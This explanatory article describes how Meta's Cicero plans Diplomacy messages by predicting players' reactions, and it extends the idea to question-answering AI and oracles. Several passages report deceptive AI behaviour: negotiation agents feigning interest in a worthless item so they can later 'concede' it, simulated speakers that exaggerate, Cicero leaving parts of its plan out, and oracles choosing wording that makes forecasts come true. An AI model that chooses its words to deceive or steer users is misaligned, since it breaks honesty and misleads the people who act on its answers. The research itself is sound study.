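# Message planning by predicting other players' reactions in Diplomacy-playing AI, and what it shows about AI answerers

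## What is message planning, and why does Diplomacy need it?

Message planning means choosing what to say by predicting what the recipient will do after reading it. An employee who mentions a rival job offer when asking for a raise does this by guessing, rather than calculating, how the manager will react. A computer program needs a *reaction model*, which is any model that predicts a recipient's actions given a message and the situation. One well-documented program with such a model is Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero played against people in an online league and wrote to them in ordinary English.

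### The game

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling one European power just before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, plus a few special coastlines. Supply centres, found in 34 of the regions, count towards victory and determine how many armies and fleets a player may keep. A player who holds 18 supply centres wins outright, but this seldom happens, and most games end by agreement or at a set date (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, supplement to the Cicero article). When Cicero's games ended this way, the players divided the score in proportion to the square of their number of supply centres, so a player with ten received four times as much as a player with five. The average share is 1/7, or about 0.143.

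In each main turn, the players first negotiate, mostly in private and in pairs. They may promise, threaten, gossip or lie, and their agreements aren't binding. Then all seven write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player's full set of orders for one turn is called an *action*. Diplomacy with negotiation is called *full-press*; in *no-press* Diplomacy, players submit orders without any conversation.

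Players need to talk because of the combat rules. All units have the same strength, only one may occupy a region, and there are no dice, so an army attacking another on its own fails. To succeed, it needs a second unit to give up its own move and *support* the attack, which raises the attacker's strength to two. That second unit may belong to another player, and since nobody starts with more than four units, foreign help is often the quickest way to advance.

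A support order counts only if it matches the move the other unit makes. In an example from Wizards of the Coast's *Diplomacy Rules* (2008), an army in Bohemia is ordered to support an army moving from Munich to Silesia. If the Munich army moves to Tyrolia instead, the support is void, and it does not become support for holding in place. An enemy can also cut support by attacking the supporting unit from a province other than the one the support is directed against. General goodwill therefore helps two players little on the board until they agree which unit will support which move, and each must then trust the other to write the agreed order.

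### What one request is worth

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate Cicero's design with such a request. Cicero, playing Austria, proposes to Italy that they work together and asks for support into Bohemia. In the plan behind the message, Austria orders its army from Vienna to Bohemia, and Italy orders its army in Tyrolia to support that move.

Suppose a German army is in Bohemia. If Italy leaves its army idle, Austria attacks with a strength of one against one and stays in Vienna. If Italy writes the support order, Austria attacks with two against one, drives the German army out and takes the region. Austria writes the same order in both cases, so the result depends on what Italy writes. Austria's message helps it this turn only if it changes Italy's order, so a request gains nothing if the Italian player had already decided to help or would never help.

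There are exceptions over several turns. A friendly note may build trust that helps the sender three turns later, and a question may get information that changes the sender's own orders. Cicero's planning left out the long-term value of trust because, according to Bakhtin and colleagues, it reasoned about dialogue only in terms of players' actions in the current turn.

### The definition in symbols

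Let *m* be a message, *a* the sender's action and *b* the recipient's. The recipient's *policy*, π(b | m), gives a probability for each action the recipient might take after reading *m*. Let v(a, b) be the sender's *expected value*, which in Diplomacy is the share of the final score the sender can expect if the two players take those actions. The value of the message is then

V(m) = Σ π(b | m) · v(a, b),

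where the sum runs over everything the recipient might do. A sender who plans messages works out V(m) for several candidates, silence among them, and lets the comparison decide what to send. If a message leaves π unchanged, its value equals that of silence.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula. Austria is attacking Bohemia as before, and this turn is also moving its fleet out of Trieste, a supply centre next to Tyrolia. Italy's army can support the attack, move into Trieste, or hold. These outcomes are worth 0.20, 0.10 and 0.14 to Austria, respectively.

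| Austria's message | Chance Italy supports | Chance Italy enters Trieste | Chance Italy holds | V(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.144 |
| Request for support | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.172 |
| Request for support, with news that the fleet is leaving Trieste | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.134 |

The plain request works better than silence. The longer request is just as truthful and more candid, but it works worse than silence because it reveals an undefended supply centre to Italy. Both requests serve the same plan, so a sender who looked only at the plan would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

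The ranking of drafts depends on π, but the sender never sees the recipient's real policy and has to predict it. If the reaction model is poor, the ranking will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

Research on ordinary language uses a closely related formula. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) compares cooperative speakers with different goals. A belief-oriented speaker tries to make the listener's beliefs about the world accurate. An action-oriented speaker picks the best action in advance and tries to get the listener to take it. A combined speaker weighs every action the listener might take by its reward. This is the sum above, except that it uses the listener's reward where a Diplomacy player would use its own score.

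Cooperative speakers did not always tell the truth. In one simulation, the listener had to choose among three objects, whose worth depended on their colour and shape, after a single message about what one colour or shape was worth. The researchers ran all 84 possible sets of three. The listener earned 0.54 on average with the belief-oriented speaker, which always told the truth, and 1.28 with the combined speaker, which told the truth 36% of the time. The combined speaker's exaggerations helped by pushing the listener harder towards the right object. But when the listener carried the same belief over to other sets of objects, the average reward fell to 0.52, slightly below what honest messages gave. The simulated listener believed every word, which few people would do for long. Sumers and colleagues also found that the combined speaker became more truthful when it took a larger set of possible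 choices into account. Still, it said false things even though its only aim was to help the listener make a good choice on that occasion.

### Three kinds of speaker

Programs that talk to people can arrive at their words in quite different ways, and three of them matter for Diplomacy.

An *imitating speaker* is trained on human messages to produce what a person would probably say at a given point in the conversation. It has no goal of its own. If people in its training data asked for support in similar positions, it will produce the same request, whether or not the request makes sense.

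A *plan-wording speaker* receives a plan from elsewhere and puts it into words. For example, if the plan is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with its partner's help, Cicero's language model might write a message asking the partner to support that move. The plan may be based on a careful prediction of the recipient's response, but the speaker does not check whether one phrasing would work better than another.

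A *draft-comparing speaker* writes several messages, predicts what the recipient would do after each, and uses the predictions to choose among the messages or discard some. This fully fits the formula for message planning because the reaction model takes the actual draft as input.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), an early experiment, tested whether a model that imitates human negotiators does better when it compares possible messages before sending one. Two parties had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls, and neither knew what the items were worth to the other. A model trained to imitate 5,808 human negotiations wrote fluent English but bargained badly because it gave way too easily. The researchers then had the same model write 10 candidate messages per turn, simulate five continuations of the conversation for each, and send the candidate with the best average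 result. Against the model that only imitated, this version scored 7.3 points out of 10 to its opponent's 5.1. Against people, who do not respond the way a model of them does, the gain was smaller. The average score rose from 4.7 to 5.2, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 72.1%.

Lewis and colleagues also let a model practise against a fixed copy of the imitator and adjusted it towards whatever had earned points. This blurs the distinction, because the model doesn't compare drafts before it speaks, but training has already shaped how it talks according to what earned points. Some of their goal-driven agents feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could "concede" it later, although nobody had programmed them to deceive. So to tell whether a model chooses words for their effect, we have to look at its training as well as what it computes before each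 message.

### Cicero and its predecessors

Cicero combines elements of all three speakers. Its language model has 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by today's standards. Meta's researchers trained it first on internet text and then on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games on the website webDiplomacy.net. This training alone would have produced an imitating speaker, but they connected the model to a planner. The planner uses an algorithm called piKL to predict every other player's actions from the board and the conversation, then chooses Cicero's own action. It gives the language model an *intent*, meaning the planned actions of sender and recipient on which a message is conditioned, and the language model puts it into words. Several filters then check each draft. One of them, the value-based filter, discards drafts whose predicted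 effect on the recipient is worst for Cicero.

Cicero scored more than double the human average in its league, but *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) notes that the original work left unclear whether language or strategy explained the score.

Earlier programs negotiated in much more limited languages. In 2002 a group of programmers released DAIDE, a formal syntax for proposing alliances and moves, and *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) lists Albert and DipBlue among the Diplomacy players that followed. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) had their agents agree on contracts instead of chatting. In *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon (2015) built an agent for the trading game Settlers of Catan with 70 fixed offers and three possible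 replies. It won 53% of its games against three rule-based bots, compared with 27% for an agent that had learned its offers from human play. A program with so few possible messages can estimate the value of each one, but a program writing in free English can only sample a few drafts and compare those.

### From players to answerers

Most people who talk to an AI system are asking it questions, not playing a game against it. An *answerer* is an AI system whose outputs are answers to its users' questions, such as a chat assistant. Writers on AI safety have long discussed a related but more advanced system, the *oracle*. This is a proposed AI that its makers restrict so that it "does not act in the world except by answering questions" (*Thinking inside the box*).

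The exception is large. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, observe that even an oracle with every other channel sealed off affects the world through its answers, because people read them and act. A message's *downstream effect* is what happens in the world because someone read it. Italy's support order is a downstream effect of Austria's request, and a patient's decision to stop taking a medicine may be a downstream effect of a chat assistant's reply.

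Armstrong and O'Rourke give a numerical example in which investors and customers react to an oracle's profit forecasts. A company ends up with 70% of the profit it would have made anyway, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. If it was going to make 6 and the oracle predicts 6, it makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong because people reacted to it. An oracle that allowed for its own influence would predict 10.5, and the company would make 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. That forecast is accurate, but it is far from the 6 the company would have made without a forecast.

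In this case only one forecast confirms itself, so the oracle has no real choice. Other questions have several self-confirming answers. Predicting that a shaky bank will fail can start the run that ruins it, while predicting that it will survive can keep depositors calm. Either prediction could prove accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle should give. The oracle can also choose its wording, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may choose wording that makes it come true.

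The formula for V(m) applies unchanged to answerers. The message is the answer, π(b | m) describes what the user will do after reading it, and v scores the outcome. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) uses nearly the same mathematics for a person answering a "why?" question, who picks the answer that will lead the listener to the best decision. It assumes a perfectly cooperative speaker who wants only to be useful. For an AI system, this means assuming that v scores only usefulness to the user, which someone has to check. Even where the assumption holds, it doesn't guarantee true answers, as Sumers and colleagues showed with simulated speakers.

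An answerer can predict how its answers will affect people without choosing its words to produce those effects. A weather service knows that a storm warning will empty the beaches, but it still issues the forecast that its measurements support. For any answerer, we therefore need to find out both whether it models how an answer will change what the user does and whether its words are selected based on that change, either by the answerer itself or through its training.

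## How does Cicero predict what a player will do after a conversation?

Cicero predicts what each of the other players will do by using its planning algorithm, piKL, to weigh two estimates against each other. The first is what people have usually done in a similar position after a similar conversation, and the second is what each possible action would be worth to the player who takes it. Cicero uses both because players could easily manipulate a prediction based only on past behaviour through what they say, and self-interest alone doesn't take the conversation into account.

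### The anchor policy

The estimate of usual behaviour is called the *anchor policy*. It comes from a language model that Meta's researchers trained on human games to predict players' orders. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they started from a model that could already predict Diplomacy messages, which worked better than starting from one trained on general internet text. The model takes in the board, recent orders, the messages and a rating of the player's skill, and it outputs a list of orders in shorthand, such as "A BUD GAL" for an army moving from Budapest to Galicia.

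Cicero's anchor policy therefore predicts a player's orders at the end of the turn directly from the conversation so far, without first predicting the player's replies. Researchers have since trained language models to predict a person's next utterance, as in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026).

A player has too many possible actions for Cicero to compare them all. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 26 valid orders per unit, so a player with five units has nearly 12 million combinations. For each player, Cicero samples 30 actions from the anchor policy, adds 30 promising ones from a model that needs less compute and ignores conversation, and keeps the 35 that the anchor policy rates most likely. It gives anything outside this list zero probability, however good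 the action might be.

### Why imitation alone is brittle

The anchor policy already takes the conversation into account, but it isn't enough on its own because a false message can change its predictions. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the model predicts England's orders. At first it gives a probability of about 94% to England convoying an army to Norway, a natural continuation of its opening. Then Russia, which would much prefer that army in Belgium, writes "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England never agreed to this, but the model now gives a probability of 85% to a convoy to Belgium.

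In human games, players seldom thank someone for an agreement unless they have reached one, so the message is good evidence of an agreement but doesn't create one. A model trained only to imitate can't distinguish a message that causes an action from one that tends to accompany it. Meta (2022) gives a similar example, in which a player tells the program they are glad it agreed to move out of Paris, and the program may then leave Paris even when this is a clear blunder.

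The same weakness showed up in simulated games. When one Cicero played six agents that only imitated people, Brown and colleagues found that sending about four times as many messages raised its average share of the score from 32.0% to 50.4%. The imitators had learned from the human data that frequent friendly messages go with friendly behaviour, so any player could exploit them by sending more messages. Against six copies of Cicero, sending more messages raised the score only from 14.3% to 15.7%, which is within the margin of error.

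### How piKL corrects the anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL to make predictions that are both human-like and sensible. The algorithm assumes that each player tries to score well while staying close to the anchor policy. Let τ(a) be the anchor probability of action a, π(a) the probability that piKL predicts, and Q(a) the action's expected value given what the other players are likely to do. Each player then chooses π to maximise

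U(π) = Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(π‖τ).

The last term contains the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)).

For each action, this takes the logarithm of how many times more likely π makes it than τ does, then averages these logarithms using the probabilities in π. The result is zero if the two policies are the same and large when π gives high probability to actions that are rare under τ. The number λ, the *anchor strength*, sets the size of the penalty for departing from usual behaviour.

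At the best π, shifting a little probability from one action to another no longer changes U. This requires Q(a) − λ · log(π(a)/τ(a)) to be the same for every action, and solving for π(a) gives the response rule

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where the sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. The rule starts from the anchor probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value. If one action is worth λ more than another, its odds rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A very large λ leaves the anchor policy almost unchanged, and a very small one puts nearly all the probability on the most valuable action. If the anchor policy treats all actions as equally likely, the rule reduces to the *quantal response equilibrium*, an older model from economics in which people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones.

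Q(a) isn't fixed, because the value of an attack depends on whether the defender expects it. piKL therefore updates its predictions over many rounds. In each round, it computes every player's response to the current predictions and averages that response into them, so the hundredth round counts for one hundredth of the average. Jacob and colleagues prove that this process settles into an equilibrium, in which no player could raise their U by changing only their own policy.

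### Retreat or attack: an example

An invented example with fixed values shows how conversation and self-interest together affect the prediction. England can retreat, which is worth 0.16 to it, or attack, which is worth 0.14. The anchor policy gives retreat a probability of 0.2 before any conversation and 0.7 after a friendly exchange.

| Anchor strength λ | Predicted chance of retreat before the exchange | After the exchange |
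|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

In the middle row before the exchange, retreating is worth 0.02 more than attacking. This difference equals λ, so the odds of retreat rise from 0.25 to about 0.68, a probability of 0.40. England doesn't retreat every time because that would add 0.016 to its expected value compared with the anchor policy, but the KL penalty for departing so far from the anchor would be 0.032. Retreating 40% of the time adds 0.004 for a penalty of 0.002.

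With λ at 0.002, Cicero predicts that England will retreat whatever anyone writes, because the difference in value is ten times λ. Raising λ to 0.2 gives the same difference little effect, so the prediction depends mostly on the conversation.

If attacking were worth 0.20 instead of 0.14, the same friendly exchange would raise the predicted chance of retreat only from 0.03 to 0.24 at a λ of 0.02. In this model, messages have little effect when the recipient has much to gain by ignoring them, so a request is most likely to work when the recipient is nearly indifferent.

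The example leaves out one way a conversation can affect what England does. If the conversation also makes France more likely to withdraw, the values of retreating and attacking change for England too. piKL accounts for this over its rounds because the conversation shapes Cicero's own anchor policy as well as England's.

### Why λ is drawn from a distribution

Players differ in how closely they follow convention, and Cicero doesn't know which kind it is facing. It therefore uses a variant of piKL called *distributional lambda piKL* (DiL-piKL), which draws a new λ for each player in every round. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues describe each value of λ as a type of player. High-λ types do what people usually do after such a conversation, while low-λ types mainly pursue their own advantage.

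Mixing types also keeps the predictions from becoming too confident. Suppose two actions have the same anchor probability, but one is worth 0.06 less than the other. If every player has a λ of 0.01, the chance of the worse action is about 0.2%. If half the players have a λ of 0.1 and the rest stay at 0.01, the chance is about 18%. Human players do make such moves, and a plan that fails badly against them would look safe at 0.2% but risky at 18%.

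Cicero uses six equally likely values of λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. In the original retreat-or-attack example, these values give an average chance of retreat of 0.57 before the friendly exchange and 0.87 after it. Brown and colleagues scale all the values up when a player's final score is very uncertain, because they had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to small differences in value then. They multiply the values by ten on the first turn, which makes the predicted openings as varied as people's.

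Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tested the idea of mixed types in Diplomacy without conversation. Their two Diplodocus agents, trained with DiL-piKL, averaged 28% and 29% of the score in games against a range of other programs. An agent trained to beat pure imitators averaged 18%. In a tournament with 62 human participants, the Diplodocus agents averaged 26% and 27% and the other agent 23%. Each of these figures has a standard error of four points, so the human games alone don't establish that the Diplodocus agents are stronger.

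### How well does piKL predict people?

Jacob and colleagues compared piKL's predictions with the orders people gave in 226 games played without conversation. With λ at 0.1, piKL was about as accurate as imitation alone, and an agent that played by its predictions scored 1.4 times as much as the imitator. Search that wasn't anchored to imitation played strongly but predicted people's orders less accurately. In chess and Go, a related method predicted moves more accurately than imitation alone. For chess players rated around 1900, it raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%.

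In Diplomacy, then, piKL played better than imitation, and its predictions were about as accurate on average. These tests involved no messages, so they don't measure how well Cicero predicts a message's effect. The games with extra chatter come closer to measuring that, and they suggest that piKL makes predictions harder to manipulate, though all the players in them were programs.

The method has since proved useful for modelling the people a program is meant to help. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, which required a model of how human builders act. The best of the human models they tried combined imitation with search, as piKL does. Real players needed significantly fewer actions to finish their houses with the resulting assistant.

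### Predicting players pair by pair

Conversations in Diplomacy are private, so Cicero has to predict each player's moves using only what that player knows. Suppose Cicero, playing Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice. France hasn't seen the message and can't adjust to it. If Cicero ran piKL once for all seven players with every message it had seen, its prediction for France would wrongly take that message into account.

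Cicero avoids this by making a separate prediction for each opponent. To predict Austria, it computes anchor policies for itself and Austria from their conversation, the board and recent orders. It then runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL for this pair. In each round, a faster model that doesn't read messages fills in orders for the other five players, given the orders Cicero and Austria have just chosen in that round. Cicero repeats the procedure for each of the other opponents.

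Predicting each player's orders separately creates a new problem, because players also coordinate in conversations that Cicero can't see. Brown and colleagues give the example of Germany agreeing to support a French army into either Ruhr or Munich. Cicero might give each destination a 50% chance, both for France's move and for Germany's support. If it drew the two orders independently, they would fail to match half the time, although two allies who have just talked would rarely make that mistake.

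To account for how players' orders depend on each other, Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of orders from its separate predictions. It weights each combination by its probability under a model of all players' joint behaviour, divided by its probability if everyone acted independently. Suppose France and Germany have agreed to coordinate, but Cicero can't see their messages. The joint model gives each matching pair of orders a probability of 0.45 and each mismatch 0.05, while independent choice would give every pair 0.25. A match then gets a weight of 1.8 and a mismatch 0.2, so Cicero predicts that France and Germany will coordinate nine times out of ten.

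### Where the values come from

In Cicero, the values Q(a) come from a neural network called the *value function*, which estimates each player's share of the final score from the board position after a set of orders. Human games alone are a poor basis for training it, because the dataset has only about 100,000 final results and the result of a game is weak evidence of how good a position was halfway through.

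Programs for chess and Go solved this problem by *self-play*, in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. Self-play can fail in Diplomacy because players can cooperate in many workable ways, and the copies may settle on conventions that no human shares. DORA, an earlier program trained by self-play without human data, reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. But in the tournament with human players described above, it averaged only 13% and ranked 32nd of 43. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA correctly predicted only 29.1% of the orders people gave.

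Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta therefore used another variant of piKL, *Correlated and Shared piKL*, to keep Cicero's self-play close to human behaviour. The copies of Cicero exchanged no messages, because simulating millions of conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. But the people in the training data had talked to one another, so their orders fit together. A model that predicts all seven players' orders jointly reproduces much of this coordination without taking any messages as input, and the variant uses this model as a single anchor for all players. With 35 actions per player there are about 64 billion joint actions, so the researchers trained with a sampled approximation.

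An agent using this value function scored 55% against six agents that coordinated their orders, while an agent whose value function came from self-play with independent players scored 47%. Against agents that acted independently, the first agent scored 22% and the second 26%. Cicero's score against six imitators fell from 32.0% to 25.8% when Brown and colleagues replaced its value function with one trained only on human games.

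The value function does not take messages as input, so it assigns a position the same value whether England is grateful or holds a grudge, as long as the units are in the same places. Messages affect Cicero's predictions only through the anchor policies, which make particular orders more or less likely this turn.

### England's three replies

Bakhtin and colleagues demonstrate the whole reaction model with one position. Cicero is playing France and is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to end. It has just proposed a truce so that England could attack Russia and France could attack Italy. The researchers then tried three different replies from England and compared Cicero's predictions and plans after each.

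In one version, England accepts and offers to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero then predicts with 85% probability that England will retreat to the North Sea. Cicero withdraws its fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

In another conversation, England refuses, pointing out that France has been fighting it all game and might betray it. Cicero now predicts an English attack about 90% of the time. It keeps its armies on the coast and sends its fleet against Edinburgh.

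England can also accept on the condition that France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, which would suit England very well. A model that only imitates human players might comply, since the reply looks like the start of an agreement. Cicero still withdraws its fleet to the North Atlantic, but it keeps its armies in place because giving up Kiel and Holland would leave it too exposed.

Cicero turns down this last offer because its value function gives a low score to the positions that could follow if France moved out. It doesn't need to decide whether England sincerely intends to leave the Channel. The researchers chose this position to illustrate the method, so it shows how the parts interact, but not how often the predictions come true.

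### Lies without a lie detector

Players in Diplomacy lie, but during play Cicero has no separate component that labels messages true or false. It relies on the response rule to account for lies. A promise raises the anchor probability that the player will keep it, because in human games players often do what they have said. The value term shifts the prediction toward betrayal if the player would gain by breaking the promise. In the version of the earlier example where attacking is worth 0.20, the predicted chance of attack is still 76% after England's friendly message, at a λ of 0.02.

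This works best for lies about orders that bring the liar a visible gain on the board. Later work on a dedicated lie detector suggests the same limit. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Cicero's value function to check proposals between human players. For each proposal, it calculates how much the recipient would gain by going along if the sender kept their word, how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it, and how much the sender would gain from the recipient's compliance. A classifier combines these three numbers with the wording of the message.

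The detector flagged 20 of 1,000 test messages as lies and was right about 19 of them. The senders themselves had marked 80 messages as lies, so it missed 61. In 41 of those, the program had found no concrete proposal to evaluate, because they were lies of other kinds, such as false excuses or feigned loyalty. A value function that takes only the board as input is little help in judging such messages. For these, Cicero must depend on the anchor policy, which reflects how people usually behaved after similar words, whether or not those words were true.

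### How Cicero picks its own action

Once Cicero has predicted everyone else, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ · log τ(a),

where Q(a) is now Cicero's own expected value against the combined prediction, τ(a) is the probability that a human in its place would take this action after the same conversations, and λ is 0.003. The logarithm penalises actions that would look surprising given what Cicero and the others have said.

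The penalty is small. Suppose one action fits the conversation and has an anchor probability of 0.6, while a second contradicts it and has an anchor probability of 0.05. Their penalties differ by 0.003 × log 12, or about 0.0075, which is roughly a twentieth of an average player's share of the score. Cicero takes the second action if its value exceeds the first's by more than that. Otherwise, it takes the first.

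Most of the λ values that Cicero uses for other players are larger than the one it uses to choose its own orders, so conversation influences its predictions of them more than its own orders. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues designed their agents the same way, reasoning that other players don't know what type of player they are facing. While predicting, Cicero draws its own λ from the same wide range as everyone else's, so when it plays France, it predicts how England would respond to a France that might be conventional or opportunistic. It then uses the low value to choose its own action. That action also becomes half of the intent behind its next message, and Cicero recalculates the action and the intent whenever it sends or receives a message.

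## How does Cicero decide what to propose?

Before Cicero writes to another player, it chooses an intent, which consists of the orders it will give its own units and the orders it will try to get the other player to give. Meta's researchers had to train the language model to follow an intent and give the planner a rule for choosing one.

### An intent is a pair of actions

Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the actions that its sender and recipient would most likely take if nobody wrote anything after it. These actions run from the current turn through the next turn in which units move.

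Cicero's intents contain only orders, whereas a person's intent in writing may be to reassure someone or to find something out. The planner already works with orders, so it can compare possible intents by their expected value. The language model doesn't have to learn which moves are legal or wise, because the planner has already determined that.

Let *x* be the board and the conversation so far, *m* a message and *z* an intent. The probability that a person would send *m* is then

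P(m | x) = Σ P(m | x, z) · P(z | x),

where the sum runs over all intents. An imitating speaker reproduces both factors, so it proposes what people usually propose and words it as they usually would. Cicero keeps the first factor, which covers the wording, and replaces the second with its planner's choice. It can therefore write like the people in its training data while proposing better moves than they did.

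Unlike the contracts in Kramár and colleagues' work, an intent is hidden from the recipient, who sees only the English message.

### Labelling 12.9 million messages

The language model needed examples of messages paired with intents to learn how people word a given plan. The records from webDiplomacy.net contain messages and orders but no intents, so the researchers labeled all 12.9 million messages automatically.

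Bakhtin and colleagues could have used the orders that the two players submitted at the end of the turn, but they give two reasons why these often don't fit the message. First, players change their plans as they talk. In their example, England asks whether France wants the English fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. France replies that its army in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. The final orders fit England's second message but not its first, which offered to support the army staying in Belgium.

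The other reason is that players lie. If a player promises support and then attacks, using their final orders as the plan for that message pairs a friendly promise with a hostile plan. A language model trained on many such pairs could learn to write friendly promises whenever the planner gave it a hostile plan.

Brown and colleagues therefore labelled each message with predicted orders. They trained a model to predict a player's orders from the board and the conversation, then had it predict orders as if the conversation had stopped at that message. The model used all of the sender's conversations up to that point to predict the sender's orders, but only the conversation with the sender to predict the recipient's, so that it would predict the orders of someone coordinating with the sender alone. The researchers also inserted an invented line, "I've entered those orders," from each player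 after the message. With these lines, England's question about Belgium is labelled with the orders that would follow if France said yes.

The researchers also wanted to train this prediction model on honest turns, but they had no record of who had lied, so they looked for turns likely to provoke complaints. They used a language model trained without intents to estimate how likely each player was to begin the next turn by sending another player a message such as "you lied to me last turn". They scored each turn by the highest total likelihood for any pair of players, then dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

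This method can miss lies that nobody would complain about, and it probably left many in the data. In twelve games whose players marked their own lies, Wongkamjan and colleagues count 842 lies among 17,289 messages, or 4.9%. Players usually send several messages in a turn, so the share of turns containing a lie is probably higher. The labels can still be useful if most promises in the data are sincere, because the model will then predict that a player who promises support will give it. A false promise is therefore labeled with the promised support, and the language model learns from it how someone who plans to give support would write.

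Brown and colleagues tested the labels on 194 messages whose orders they had written down by hand. The simplest version of the prediction model included those orders in 77% of cases. Starting from a model already trained to predict Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, adding the lines of agreement raised it to 93%, and dropping the suspect turns raised it to 97%, a final gain of about eight messages.

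The test checks only the orders that a message refers to, which may be a small part of the intent. In a sample that Brown and colleagues constructed, the intent contains nine orders for the current turn, but the message, from Turkey to Austria, refers to only two of them: a Turkish fleet's move into the Ionian Sea and an Austrian fleet's support for it.

### Cicero speaks from its real plan

During play, Cicero's half of the intent is the action it currently plans to take. A member of the team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, wrote that Cicero "always inputs the action it actually intends to take". The planner gives the language model only one action for Cicero, so that Cicero's messages and orders agree.

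Bakhtin and colleagues chose this rule because it makes Cicero as honest as possible and helps it coordinate. If Cicero lied to an ally about where its own army was going, it would waste the support it had asked for.

The rule is risky when Cicero plans to attack the player it is writing to, because the message may reveal the target. The language model is also less reliable with hostile intents. People seldom announce an attack to its victim, which leaves few training messages labeled with such a plan. Cicero handles these problems by discarding some drafts after writing them.

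Even when Cicero bases a message on its real plan, it can leave parts of the plan out. Bakhtin and colleagues gave the language model three plans for England in the same position. In one, England convoys an army to Norway and also moves against Russia in the Barents Sea. The model's message to Germany mentioned both moves, but its message to Russia only asked whether Russia would mind an English army in Norway. In another plan, England makes the same convoy but supports France into Belgium instead of entering the Barents Sea. The message to Russia was identical, so Russia could not have learned from it whether England was about to attack.

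A true statement can also become false later in the turn, because Cicero recalculates its plan after every message. Cicero's honesty is disputed. Its designers aimed for honesty, but *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classes it as deceptive in function.

Other researchers can read the planner's intents because it outputs them as ordinary Diplomacy orders. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* compares what players planned with what they wrote and did. The researchers had to ask human players to enter their planned moves before each negotiation, but they could log Cicero's intents directly, and they recorded 2,632 of them over 24 games.

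### Choosing the recipient's half

Cicero has more freedom with the recipient's half of the intent, because it can ask the other player for anything. It narrows the choice with two tests. An action passes the first test if piKL predicts that the recipient is at least a tenth as likely to choose it as their most likely action.

The second test applies the same one-tenth rule to an *imitation intent model*, which the researchers trained on the labelled messages to predict the intent of the next message a person would send. This model estimates what a person in Cicero's place would write about, rather than what the recipient will do, which piKL estimates. The two can differ a great deal because players often ask for things they are unlikely to get and seldom ask for a move that everyone expects.

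Let π(b) be the piKL probability of the recipient's action *b*, and h(b) its probability under the imitation intent model. Let a\* be Cicero's planned action and v(a\*, b) Cicero's expected value if both players follow the plan. Cicero proposes the action *b* with the highest v(a\*, b) among those that satisfy

π(b) ≥ 0.1 · max π and h(b) ≥ 0.1 · max h.

If no action passes both tests, Cicero uses the one that the imitation intent model rates most likely. Before planning, Cicero also draws an action from this model for each of the two players, to make sure that it considers at least one action suited to the conversation.

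According to Brown and colleagues, the test based on human messages limits Cicero to proposals a person might make, which are also the ones the language model has learned to write about. The piKL test can allow moves that are better for the recipient than those people usually play. Another member of the team, also writing as MetaAI_Official, explained that the language model could suggest good moves to human players because the planner had found those moves and supplied them in the intent.

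Cicero plans later turns less carefully. It fills in the intent for those turns with the imitation intent model's most likely continuation, because the future position is too uncertain for careful planning to be worth the time.

### An example: what to ask of Italy

Suppose Cicero is playing Austria and is about to write to Italy. Italy could attack France, support Austria's army into Bohemia, or move its own army out of Venice, a supply centre on the Austrian border. Italy's other actions have probabilities too low to pass. The numbers in this example are invented.

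| Italy's action | piKL probability | Imitation probability | Value to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack France | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Support Austria into Bohemia | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Leave Venice | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

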